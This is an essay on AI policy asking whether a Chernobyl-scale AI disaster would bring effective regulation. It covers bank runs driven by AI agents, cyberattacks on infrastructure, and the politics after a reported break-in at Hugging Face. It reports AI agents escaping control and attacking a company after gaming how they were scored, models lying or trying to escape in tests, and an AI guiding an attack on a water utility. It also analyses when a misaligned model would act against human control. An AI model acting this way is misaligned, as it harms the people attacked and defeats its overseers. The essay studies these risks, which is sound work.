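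Customers in the run on Silicon Valley Bank used phones and group chats. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in a November 2026 speech that AI agents could be faster. He said agents could notice better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically, in runs "that unfold in minutes" (Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Bill Foster, a member of Congress, had told regulators in June that with AI agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds, according to Banking Dive.

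In the example above, agents would shorten the time the bank has to find help, but they wouldn't change the 35% of deposits it can afford to lose. If 1% of deposits leave every hour, the bank has 35 hours to arrange a loan from the central bank. If 1% leave every minute, it has 35 minutes. Central bank money that would have saved the bank might arrive after it had sold the loans it made to customers at a loss.

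Danielsson argues that this loss of time could itself encourage runs. In a shock, any investor must choose between running and staying. An AI that stays may calm the market by buying when others are selling. But if it predicts that official help will arrive too late, it has more reason to run, and to do so before everyone else. Danielsson thinks crises that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet seen a bank run led by AI agents. But banks already use AI heavily to manage their own cash, so their systems might run before their customers' chatbots do.

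Ordinary customers' agents seem unlikely to empty the banks soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Customers of three of the biggest American banks keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (PYMNTS, 2026). Agents might eventually move that money, but moving it for a better rate is different from withdrawing it for fear that a bank will fail. The US government also insures deposits up to $250,000, so most households have no reason to run. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, about 94% of the money was uninsured. An agent that manages a company's cash is therefore much more dangerous than one that manages a family's savings.

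Banks can also keep agents out. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, with no way to verify that the customers had agreed. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that American banks are now limiting agents' access. Banks also have a commercial reason to do this, since agents would make it easier for customers to leave.

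An outage could start a run if people took it as a sign that a bank was insolvent. That didn't happen in Spain, where cash withdrawals rose sharply the day after the blackout but everybody knew why the machines had stopped. Danielsson argues that if the same outage happened in the middle of a financial crisis, people would take a missing payment as evidence about the bank's solvency rather than its computers. He calls this a "double coincidence" and gives 1 October 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, as an example of a bad day for an outage.

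The coincidence could be deliberate. Anyone can see when markets are under stress, and a government that wanted to do damage could wait for such a day. It could also create the stress first by selling into a thin market or spreading a deepfake about a failing bank. This makes Danielsson's route to a combined disaster more plausible than Hinton's, because the attackers would only need to stop some payments for a few hours when people were already afraid, rather than overcome every bank's backup generators.

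### How large could the damage be?

The most detailed financial estimate comes from a scenario that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published with Cambridge researchers in 2023. They assumed a major cyberattack on a financial payments system and modelled the output that 107 economies would lose over five years at three levels of severity. The estimated losses ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, with an average of $3.5 trillion when weighted by the likelihood of each level.

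Lloyd's used the three levels rather than a single threshold for a catastrophe. An average loss of $3.5 trillion is about 0.6% of what the world produces in five years. The model assumes that the attack succeeds, so the total can't show how likely the attack is or whether banks would contain it as they did in the case Kotidis and Schreft studied. The model also predates capable AI agents. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject because its members sell cyber insurance.

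Axios simply asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. They gave no loss figures or threshold. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps within one year or five. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected it to hit a few targets or one industry, because attackers would be foolish to use up their best methods on everything at once. That is a fairly strong reason to doubt that attackers would deliberately hit finance, power and communications together. It doesn't apply to accidents, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, worried that a government could lose control of an AI agent it had planted in another country's infrastructure.

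Seven interviews can show how an attack could happen, but not how common those worries are among experts, let alone how likely the attacks are.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revised their answers, a process called the Delphi method. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new precautions were taken, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic" precautions. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy.

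The 21% covers biological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking, so nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to cyberattacks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but a purely financial loss of $100 billion would also count, and that is far less serious than a million deaths. If paper losses counted, the 2010 flash crash would have met the financial threshold for about half an hour.

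Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies. They also report that the estimates agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is not very close. A forecast of 2% or 3% would also fall within that range. Because the experts rated each risk separately, the survey doesn't measure how likely two of them are to happen together.

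### How do these disasters compare with Chernobyl?

Chernobyl would count as a catastrophe in the survey because of its cost, but its projected deaths in Europe are about a sixtieth of the number needed to qualify by death toll. The table also includes Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid in September 2017 and the last customers got power back about 11 months later.

| Event or scenario | Deaths | People displaced | Cost |
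|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 30 within months, about 16,000 projected in Europe | About 350,000 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | None for long | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | At least 8 | None for long | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | About 3,000 | About 130,000 left the island | About $90 billion |
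| Lloyd's payments attack | No estimate | No estimate | $3.5 trillion over five years |

Of these scenarios, only the payments attack would cost more than Chernobyl. Its losses would be spread worldwide, whereas Chernobyl's fell mostly on Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. A market crash would be comparable in cost if the losses lasted. Neither would make homes uninhabitable, although many people could lose theirs in a severe recession.

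The two blackouts were much smaller than Chernobyl in every respect. Puerto Rico comes closest in deaths and displacement, and its death toll, like Chernobyl's, is mostly a statistical estimate. But the hurricane also destroyed houses and roads, so the blackout was only part of the cause of those deaths and displacement. To do similar harm, hackers would have to keep a region without power for months, probably by destroying equipment that takes that long to replace.

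## Would such a disaster lead to effective regulation?

A Chernobyl-scale disaster would get governments' attention. Whether good rules followed would depend on who got the blame and which policies were ready when it happened. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, and most of the disasters they examined changed less than people expected at the time.

### When do disasters change the law?

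A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, visible event that moves a problem up the policy agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how issues get the American government's attention. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise it, Kingdon's theory has three "streams" that mostly run separately:

- Problems compete for officials' attention.
- Specialists develop policies, often years before any politician wants them.
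- Politics shifts with elections, interest groups and the national mood.

A policy window opens, making a new law possible, when a problem, a ready policy and enough votes to pass it come together. A disaster mainly supplies the problem, so someone still needs to supply the other two.

In the 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a *potential* focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one area or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. In lecture slides on the same research, Birkland could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992,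 that had changed state policy as much as events such as the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. Hurricanes hit the United States in most years, so a lot of destruction evidently leads to little new policy.

The *Exxon Valdez* disaster changed the law. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for years when the tanker spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months later, in August 1990. School shootings get at least as much attention but rarely lead to new laws, because both sides of the gun debate quickly offer competing accounts of the problem.

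Scale alone isn't enough to produce effective regulation either. Covid-19 had killed more than 2 million people and was dominating Congress's business when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, but they found it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar threats. They noted that the pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts.

Attention also fades. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. Policy windows stay open only while people are focused on the disaster and recovery. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, single events tend not to open a window at all, and change comes from repeated experience of the same problem. This is a problem for the AI Chernobyl argument, which relies on one event being enough. But this research mostly covers disasters much smaller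 than Chernobyl.

Even when a law passes, it may not make anyone safer, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes. The response to one disaster can also leave a country less prepared for the next. *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?* (Birkland and a colleague, 2008) found that the focus on terrorism after September 11 had eroded the government's ability to handle natural disasters. Financial regulators who spent three years on AI trading after a crash might similarly neglect other ways AI could harm banks.

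### What would an AI warning shot need?

In 2026 a group of AI safety researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI set out eight conditions for a warning shot to work:

1. **Likely.** The event can plausibly happen.
2. **Timely.** It happens while there is still time for prevention.
3. **Visceral.** People notice it and it makes a strong impression.
4. **Sudden.** It happens quickly enough to create a single shared moment, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly.
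5. **Unexpected.** It goes well beyond what its audience thought plausible, so that they reconsider their beliefs instead of calling it bad luck.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. **Producing backlash.** It makes people hostile to further AI development rather than keener on it.
8. **Met by a ready response.** A well-developed policy already exists, and people in a good position to promote it are doing so.

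The researchers count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to limits on AI development itself. By that standard, a cyberattack that led only to better-protected power stations would be a failure. Most people would call that response useful, but it would not reduce the larger danger, and the AI Chernobyl argument depends on a response that does.

They applied the first seven conditions to several kinds of disaster, including an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. Such an attack looks likely enough, since hackers have disrupted power and fuel supplies without AI, and AI agents have done most of the work in other break-ins. One recent attempt came close to combining the two. In September, a security executive told a US Senate hearing that an AI system had directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of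 password combinations (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

An infrastructure attack easily passes the visceral test because it interrupts something people use every day. The researchers point out that the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, with its queues for petrol, made a much bigger impression than the Ukrainian blackouts, even though the hackers behind the blackouts were more sophisticated.

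A cyberattack would have a harder time seeming sudden and surprising. Cyberattacks have been getting worse for years and experts constantly warn about them, so the public may treat a bad one as more of the same. To surprise people, an attack would have to be exceptionally severe or show that AI could do something few people thought it could.

The researchers are fairly confident that an attack could be attributed to AI, because they think attackers will almost certainly use it next time and its speed could reveal its use. This seems too optimistic, because showing that attackers used AI doesn't show that they needed it to succeed. If a hacker used a chatbot to write half the code, the public might reasonably blame the hacker.

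**Backlash** is the condition they worry about most. They think the most likely result of an AI-driven attack is demand for more AI to defend against the next one. Anthropic argued similarly in 2025 when it disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign, saying that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. *Will there be warning shots?* describes the same reaction in a hypothetical case, where a terrorist uses a bioweapon and AI companies ask to rush ahead on AI for pandemic defence. The public could also blame someone else. If a hostile government attacked the grid during a wider crisis, people would blame that government and might want their own country to build stronger AI.

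Demand for defensive AI is reasonable, since AI helped Hugging Face reconstruct its break-in within hours. A government could also pay for better defences while restricting the most capable models, much as Anthropic limited access to Mythos. But the companies that sell the defences would lobby against strict limits, and they could cite the usefulness of their product. The researchers think opinion might eventually change if attacks continued and AI defences visibly failed to stop them.

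They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. This conclusion is convenient for their case for acting now, and their grades are judgements rather than measurements. But their point about defence is persuasive, and people who don't want a halt can accept it too.

They did not grade the ready response, because it depends more on preparation than on the event. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that there has been too little preparation. AI companies' safety policies cover prevention at length but include very little about working with others once prevention has failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for how they would respond to given scenarios. Some might also post a bond, which they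 would lose if they failed to act.

Companies have reasons to resist this, since a filed plan limits their freedom to improvise and mostly benefits other people. A registry would also be more useful for containing a disaster than for passing a law afterwards. Still, it would be much better than regulators and companies first discussing the problem during a blackout.

### Would an AI flash crash meet the conditions?

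The same researchers list a stock market crash as a case worth studying but don't grade it, so the assessment below is not theirs.

A flash crash does well on the first two conditions and on suddenness. Flash crashes have happened even without modern AI, and one involving AI agents could easily happen while there is still time to regulate. It would also be over in minutes.

That speed makes a flash crash less memorable. Someone in a meeting on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 could have missed it entirely. A crash that took away people's jobs and pensions would be visceral, but the losses would arrive over months, amid arguments about interest rates and government spending, so a more painful crash would also be harder to trace to a few minutes of AI trading.

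How surprising an AI-driven crash would be depends on the audience. Central bankers would probably treat it as confirmation of the warnings in their speeches, but most voters have not read those speeches.

Attribution is a serious problem. People blamed earlier market failures on a mutual fund, Navinder Sarao and Knight Capital. They tend to settle on a firm or a trader because a regulator can fine a firm and a court can punish a trader, whereas if forty trading agents reacted alike, there would be nobody to punish. An AI company would be in serious trouble only if most of those agents ran on its model, because then its name would be in the headlines.

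Voters angry about a market crash would probably want limits on AI trading. Those limits might be right for markets, but they would not affect how companies train frontier models.

A flash crash meets the last condition, because financial regulators can already halt trading, fine brokers with weak controls and search records of orders. They would probably tighten some of their rules within weeks. That would be sensible, but it would also make the problem look solved and reduce pressure for a broader law. An AI flash crash therefore seems unlikely to change how governments treat AI, although it could easily lead to changes in trading regulation.

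### What happened after four real events

| Event | Notable early response | Delay | What came late or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Pauses for individual shares, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks | Full audit trail started collecting share orders in June 2020 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | Mandatory security directive, 27 May 2021 | 20 days | Permanent rule still only a proposal in November 2024 |
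| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Congressional hearing, 24 September 2024 | 2 months | No US law on faulty software updates |
| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Kill-switch bill in Congress, 23 July 2026 | 12 days | No federal law by early December |

The 2010 crash led to quick action because the SEC could approve new exchange rules without Congress. At first, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From April 2013, they instead blocked trades outside a moving price band. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%, because the 2010 crash had not been deep enough to trigger a halt.

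These limits have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 they caused almost 1,300 halts, which made some funds harder to price. In March 2020 the market-wide halt took effect four times, and trading resumed normally each time.

The harder reforms were delayed or dropped. Investigators had struggled to piece the crash together from separate records, so less than three weeks afterward the SEC proposed a single audit trail of share orders. Data collection was delayed for ten years, partly because of disputes over cost, privacy and who would build the system. The post-crash proposal closest to a law on AI trading came from the CFTC in 2015. Its rules for automated traders would have given regulators access to their source code, but the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

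**After the Colonial attack**, by contrast, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, replaced voluntary guidelines with mandatory rules in under three weeks. It already had the power to issue orders but had chosen not to use it. Its first directive required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. Another directive, in July 2021, required specific protections. The agency rewrote it a year later after complaints that it was too rigid.

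President Biden also signed a broad executive order on cybersecurity five days after the attack. Officials had been drafting it since the discovery of an earlier Russian espionage campaign, so it was ready when the policy window opened, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in March 2022, but the agency in charge missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rules.

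The Colonial Pipeline attack is good evidence for the AI executive's view, because it led within weeks to rules that years of warnings had not produced. But those rules applied to pipeline companies, which were the victims. If AI agents attacked a power grid, governments might similarly impose strict new duties on power companies and none on the companies that build the agents.

**The CrowdStrike failure** affected far more organisations but led to less regulatory change. A company executive apologised at a hearing. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages, Microsoft worked on letting security programs run outside the core of Windows, and Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over what it said were more than $500 million in losses. Few disputed that the failure was a mistake, CrowdStrike quickly explained what had gone wrong, and most computers were working again within days. An accident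 caused by an AI company could easily have a similar outcome.

### The response to Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face did far less visible damage. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Even so, a bill was ready two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill leaves a federal agency to decide later which models and incidents it covers.

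The bill then stalled. By mid-September no AI safety bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with his own kill-switch bill, said broader AI legislation "would be impossible" before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

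At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." Some senators were more worried about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. In Liu's account, fear of AI kept turning into an argument about losing a race. A backlash can fail in this way even when everyone agrees that the incident was serious.

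The politics then changed when Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI and data centres weighed heavily for more than half of voters in an exit poll. Because the poll combined the two issues, some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

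Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new law would probably still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. January 2027, six months after the break-in, may bring an opportunity to pass a law, but only a limited one.

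California acted sooner. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The suit alleges that the company endangered the public and misled it about safety. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, at least two-thirds of these incidents could not have focused public attention because the public didn't know about them.

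OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter much more.

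*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while California called it "entirely foreseeable". Research on focusing events suggests that people responsible for a problem benefit from calling a disaster unforeseeable, because the blame then falls on chance. A prosecutor needs to argue that the disaster was foreseeable. The better experts predict an AI disaster, the easier it may be to hold a company responsible for it, but the less the disaster will shock anyone into passing a new law.

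Congress's failure to act after the Hugging Face incident is only weak evidence about what it would do after a real AI Chernobyl. Nobody lost electricity, money or medical care in the incident, and most Americans had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

### Have governments acted without a disaster?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI that did not need a catastrophe:

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and employees who raise concerns get legal protection.
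- **New York's RAISE Act**, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- **Illinois's SB 315** is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, the month of the break-in, but the state's legislature normally finishes its work in May, so lawmakers had almost certainly passed it already.

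The federal government also acted before the break-in, despite the president's dislike of regulation. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the government imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's Fable. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards.

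A report of that kind showed that harm was possible, but it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because officials knew about it before the public did. Evidently a government can still move quickly without a disaster, since the report led to a model being withdrawn three days after release, faster than the response to any of the four incidents above.

These measures may not be strong enough to count as effective regulation. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and don't make them get permission before training or releasing a model. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns the maximum first fine under New York's law in about 18 hours, and the biggest developers earn it much faster. Illinois's audits look like the most substantial requirement, but they don't start until 2028. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped,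 but the state's suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

The export controls were strong, but they lasted less than three weeks and left no standard behind. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. If so, officials can tighten or abandon it whenever they like, which makes it a poor basis for safety.

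The European Union passed a much broader law, the AI Act, in 2024 without waiting for a disaster, but it had to predict the dangers and got them partly wrong. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that calls the law a cautionary tale. Officials proposed it in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The EU has since delayed some of its key rules, and the European Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The law also largely exempts testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in.

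These measures do little to refute the executive's claim about *effective* regulation. But the four events above suggest that a disaster would mainly speed up actions officials already had the power to take. It would be much less likely to produce difficult reforms, such as the audit trail or the rules on automated traders.

Whether a disaster led to effective regulation would depend largely on which bills were ready. The two main efforts in Congress both began without a disaster. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted their bill in April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, according to Parekh. A group of senators started work on the other largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

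These bills would have very different effects. The senators' draft would make companies responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That would be much stronger than any of the state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan bill mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which California already requires, and when the draft came out in June, a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress, frightened by a disaster, passed that bill in 2027 because it was the one at hand, the law could suspend Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

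## Is it reasonable to wait for a disaster?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants a disaster, but many people expect that nothing else will move governments. Some of them plan around one, which can mean putting off the hard work on laws and safety rules until the public is frightened. Waiting looks like a poor plan if a disaster mostly speeds up what officials could already do and leads legislators to pass whichever bill is ready. But warning shots may be likely enough that it would be foolish not to prepare for one.

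### Is it wrong to hope for one?

The founder of an American group campaigning for a pause in AI development considers it callous to hope for a warning shot, since the point of AI safety work is to prevent disasters. The founder also thinks people would misunderstand such an event. For example, if an AI system running intensive-care machines decided that its patients would be better off dead, and thousands died, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

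On this view, a disaster serves as a warning only to people who already know what sort of event would show that AI is dangerous and what they would do about it. Somebody has to teach them that beforehand, so this teaching is needed whether or not a disaster comes.

Campaigners who expect only a few short windows of attention would work somewhat differently from those who don't. They would draft bills to keep in reserve, get to know officials years ahead, and avoid alarming claims that might damage their credibility before those windows open. The moral objection is to hoping for a disaster, and someone can forecast one while dreading it. An executive who forecasts a disaster and keeps building more capable models is harder to defend, because the company is adding to the risk.

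Some safety researchers have wondered whether fixing the visible faults in today's models does harm, because small failures can serve as warning shots for bigger ones. A better way for a lab to get alarming evidence is to train a copy of a model without one of the usual safety methods and publish what the copy does. If the copy starts planning to break into the company's servers, people learn how much depends on that method without anyone getting hurt. But the lab would need to contain the copy better than OpenAI contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

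### Would a clear warning come in time?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI would kill everybody. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that such an AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and they might learn only about weaker systems from it.

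It also argues that people get used to warnings. Around 2010, some said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and there was little reaction. One critic calls the idea of a "warning shot" circular, because the term ends up meaning whatever event would convince the speaker. The obvious remedy is to write down now which event would lead to which action.

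There are decent reasons to expect a clumsy attempt anyway. Companies constantly retrain and replace their models, so a model that wanted to keep its current goals might do better to act early, despite poor odds, than to wait until retraining changes them. A model's abilities are also uneven, so it could be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether it would get caught. And if there are many systems, the most overconfident one is likely to act first. Suppose 20 systems all want to escape human control, and each has a 10% chance of badly overestimating itself. If their misjudgements are independent, the chance that at least one acts too soon is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same judgement, so the chance is closer to 10%.

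The break-in at Hugging Face fits this picture fairly well. The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, attacked another company for no benefit, and got caught. After July 2026, it is hard to argue that there will be no warning at all from AI. The prediction that people will not take warnings seriously has been more accurate so far.

### Could a shock make things worse?

*Will there be warning shots?* gives two examples of bad responses to a shock. Covid drew the whole world's attention to pandemics, and experts could not rule out that it had started with a laboratory accident, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few restrictions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

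The same attacks also led to reinforced cockpit doors, as Ortega points out. The doors were cheap and fixed a weakness the hijackers had used. Good responses seem to come more easily when people can find what failed. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers identified probable causes such as damaged wiring and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies can rarely trace a model's misbehaviour to such specific causes.

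In about 2022, a researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work roughly estimated that a major warning shot would have an 85% chance of changing little, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. Frightened people reason badly, and the strictest rules might fall on the most careful companies and countries, letting reckless ones overtake them. A government might also ban private development and build the technology itself.

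The researcher called these numbers unstable, and they aren't based on data. Even if they are right, they don't settle the question, because a 3% chance of a great improvement could outweigh a 12% chance of harm if the improvement were more than four times as large as the harm. The researcher also argued that big random changes usually do damage. That is true of something that is working, but the researcher thought humanity was already very likely to lose, and conceded that a gamble makes more sense in that case.

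The worry that a disaster would help worse actors is more convincing. The American export controls of June 2026 covered Anthropic's strongest models but not its rivals' models. If a disaster led to permanent controls that were similarly selective, the market would go to whichever company had avoided attention.

### Will leaders act to save themselves?

Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote in March that "the warning signs are no longer subtle." Later that year, Krueger argued that people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are comparing AI with the wrong things. Krueger reasoned that politicians can wait for most disasters because their own lives aren't at stake, but an AI disaster could kill everybody, including them. Once they understand that, they should treat it like a possible war. Krueger's main precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments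 took seriously before anyone had set one off.

Leaders took nuclear weapons seriously by building them. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they favoured disarmament but could not agree on the details, and they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The precedent shows that leaders can recognise a mortal threat from physics alone but may need a bad fright before they restrain themselves, though it is some comfort that the Cuban crisis killed very few people.

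Fear of a rival can also discourage leaders from cooperating. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on governing AI, because losing the race also looks like an existential risk. Krueger's argument works only if leaders are more afraid of the technology than of their rivals.

### Is the talk of catastrophe itself the problem?

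AlgorithmWatch rejects the whole discussion, arguing that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies escape regulation. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that AI executives had signed, then praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Before these warnings, officials had used "AI risks" to mean documented problems such as discrimination.

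This sequence shows that talk of extinction can go together with weak rules, but not that it caused them. Internal documents showing that companies chose the message to delay rules on deepfakes or discrimination would be much better evidence. The charge would look weaker if companies backed specific limits that cost them money. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes Amodei and other AI bosses calling for regulation in September, but a general call commits them to little. Warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton and Russell, also count against the charge. And the message can backfire, as the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* suggests.

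Lind (2026) objects to rushed regulation in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. He argues that AI is a range of tools with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence, rather than a single technology, and that existing laws can handle them with some changes. He cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as unlikely allies on this. But Khan wrote that law enforcers should use their existing powers *alongside* any new efforts, so she and Trump agree less than Lind suggests.

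Lind's case is strongest for markets, where the SEC introduced trading pauses under existing law after the 2010 flash crash. The case is weaker for frontier models, because one model may be in use at a bank, a hospital and a power company at once, and each industry's regulator sees only its own part. California's suit against OpenAI is a good test. If a court uses general business law to change how OpenAI tests its models, that will support Lind's case. If the suit fails because no existing law fits, that will be evidence that a new one is needed.

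Lind uses the comparison with Covid to warn of panic, while Yudkowsky and Soares use it to point to research that governments did not restrict. Both could be right, since a frightened government can overreact to what everybody can see and still neglect the likely cause.

### The trouble with asking for proof first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding proof of danger before passing strict laws can stop the proof from appearing. Waiting for good evidence sounds sensible, and before the Hugging Face break-in even Amodei wrote that much tougher action would depend on stronger evidence of concrete danger.

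Companies hold most of the evidence of harm and decide what to publish. Microsoft never released a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns against putting product dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If lawmakers won't require disclosure until they see proof of harm, a company can delay the requirement by withholding evidence.

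A good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen about 39% of the time.

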